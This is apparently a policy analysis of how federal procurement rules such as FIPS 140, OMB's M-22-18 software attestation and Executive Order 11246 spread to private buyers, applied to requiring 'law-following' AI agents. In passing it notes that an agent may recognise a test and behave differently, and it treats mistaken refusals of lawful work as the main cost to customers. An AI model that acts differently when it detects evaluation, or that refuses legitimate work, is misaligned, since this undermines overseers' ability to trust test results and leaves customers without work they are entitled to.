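Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use software or hardware that has passed tests under FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptography. This requirement is much older than any rule on AI. Independent laboratories run the tests, and the government issues a certificate for a particular version of the product. Buyers can easily check whether a product has a certificate.

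Some vendors meet the federal encryption rule with an option that private customers don't have to use. Microsoft's Windows has a "FIPS mode", which is off by default, and in 2014 the company stopped recommending it to customers who had no government rule to follow. FIPS mode is also off by default in Red Hat's version of Linux. Amazon's cloud business runs separate network addresses for customers who need validated encryption. Private users may still get some of the benefit, because the ordinary product may contain the same tested code. These examples don't show how many private customers use the feature or what they would have used without the federal rule.

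Most private customers would notice little benefit from the setting, and it can stop older programs from working. Certification also takes time, so a vendor that fixes a flaw in a certified product may have to choose between supplying the corrected version and the certified one until the new certificate arrives.

FIPS 140 is probably the closest of these cases to a law-following clause. A vendor can build in refusals to break the law, pass the government's test and leave those refusals off for other customers. The certification delay would also be worse for AI agents, because their developers may replace a model several times a year. Automated tests that the buyer can repeat after each update would suit agents better than a certificate for one version.

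### Software security statements

In September 2022 OMB issued M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) calls this statement a "self-attestation". If a producer could not make it, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The government released a standard form for all agencies in March 2024.

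In principle, this rule was well designed to affect private markets. Most software companies develop a product once and sell it to everyone, so a company that adopted safer practices for a federal contract would also have made its private customers safer. But it is doubtful that many companies changed anything. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry group SAFECode, Lipner did not find the statement especially burdensome, because any organization with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. The rule could have had more effect on companies with weak security, but they had little time to respond.

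OMB withdrew M-22-18 on January 23, 2026, less than two years after the form appeared. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB criticised the Biden administration for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". The Biden administration had also planned to add a requirement to collect these statements to the FAR, and removing it would normally have taken a formal rulemaking. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped that plan.

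Agencies may still use the form but no longer have to, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*. If OMB adopted and then withdrew a law-following requirement, a cautious agency or a bank could likewise keep using a shared set of test methods. Test results would also be more useful to the bank than a vendor's statement about itself.

### Hiring by federal contractors

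President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in 1965. *Affirmative Action, On and Off* (Carmody 2017) explains that the order required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" to prevent discrimination in employment, and that larger contractors had to set goals and timetables for hiring minorities. Unlike a requirement that cars have airbags, this one covered how a company ran its business, so it could affect employees who never worked on a government contract.

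*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) compares workplaces that came under the order and left it at different times. In the five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace was no longer subject to the order. If only the threat of losing a contract had mattered, the growth should have stopped or reversed.

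Miller argues that the order led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and that they kept the better methods. For example, an employer that had relied on its workers to recommend friends might have set up a personnel department to find good candidates elsewhere. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the evidence for lasting effects is strong, but it is hard to know whether screening explains them because researchers can rarely see how companies hire.

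*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) used a method based on Miller's to follow firms that won federal contracts between 2000 and 2014. Unlike research on earlier data, it found no effect on the hiring or employment share of any minority group. Enforcement may have weakened by then, or companies without contracts may have adopted the same hiring practices, so that winning a contract no longer changed much. The second explanation would be a form of spillover, but the absence of an effect is not evidence for it.

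President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 59 years. His new order also makes contractors certify that they operate no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, so companies that had expanded their diversity programmes to satisfy an earlier president now had to defend them. Miller's results do not predict what employers will do next, because the workplaces he studied stopped being covered while the old order was still in force and could expect to be covered again if they won another contract.

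An AI vendor might keep some of what it had built for a law-following clause after the clause was gone. Tests and logs are worth keeping because they help the vendor find faults in its agents, just as better screening is worth keeping because it helps an employer find good workers. Refusals that annoy paying customers give the vendor no such benefit, but if it had trained them into its models, they might last until it trained new ones.

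### Rating law-following agents

Four conditions help to explain why some of these requirements reached private buyers and others did not.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Law-following agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see and test the feature | Green buildings, through a public certificate | Software security, where producers vouched for themselves | Fair |
| The cost per unit falls | Airbags | Validated encryption, where new versions can need new tests | Mixed |
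| Private buyers also want it | Energy-saving computers | FIPS mode | Poor, except in regulated industries |
| The rules are stable | Energy Star, which Congress later wrote into purchasing law | Software security | Poor |

Law-following agents are easier to test than secure software was under M-22-18, because a buyer can give an agent illegal orders and count how many it obeys. They are harder to test than airbags, because an agent may recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, which a car cannot do. Private customers also have no visible sign of compliance like the plaque in a building's lobby, so they cannot tell whether an agent would refuse to destroy evidence until someone gives the order.

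The rating on cost is mixed because the vendor and the customer face different costs. The vendor can spread the cost of training and testing over more customers, much as Ford could with airbags. The customer's main cost comes from lawful work that the agent mistakenly refuses, and selling more agents does not reduce it. A company that gives its agent ten times as many tasks will have about ten times as many mistaken refusals to sort out. That cost falls only when the agent gets better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones.

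Private demand for law-following agents is the weakest point. Outside regulated industries such as banking and health care, many customers would gain little from an agent that refuses to break the law, and some would be paying for one that stops them from doing what they want.

The rating for stability could change quickly. No federal rule requires law-following agents, and if OMB or GSA issued one, it could withdraw it as easily as OMB withdrew M-22-18. A statute would last longer. But FIPS 140 has survived several changes of government, and many private customers still leave FIPS mode off, so a stable rule does not make up for a lack of private demand. Reducing wrongful refusals would help more than a statute, because it would lower the customer's cost and remove the main reason honest customers have to avoid these agents.
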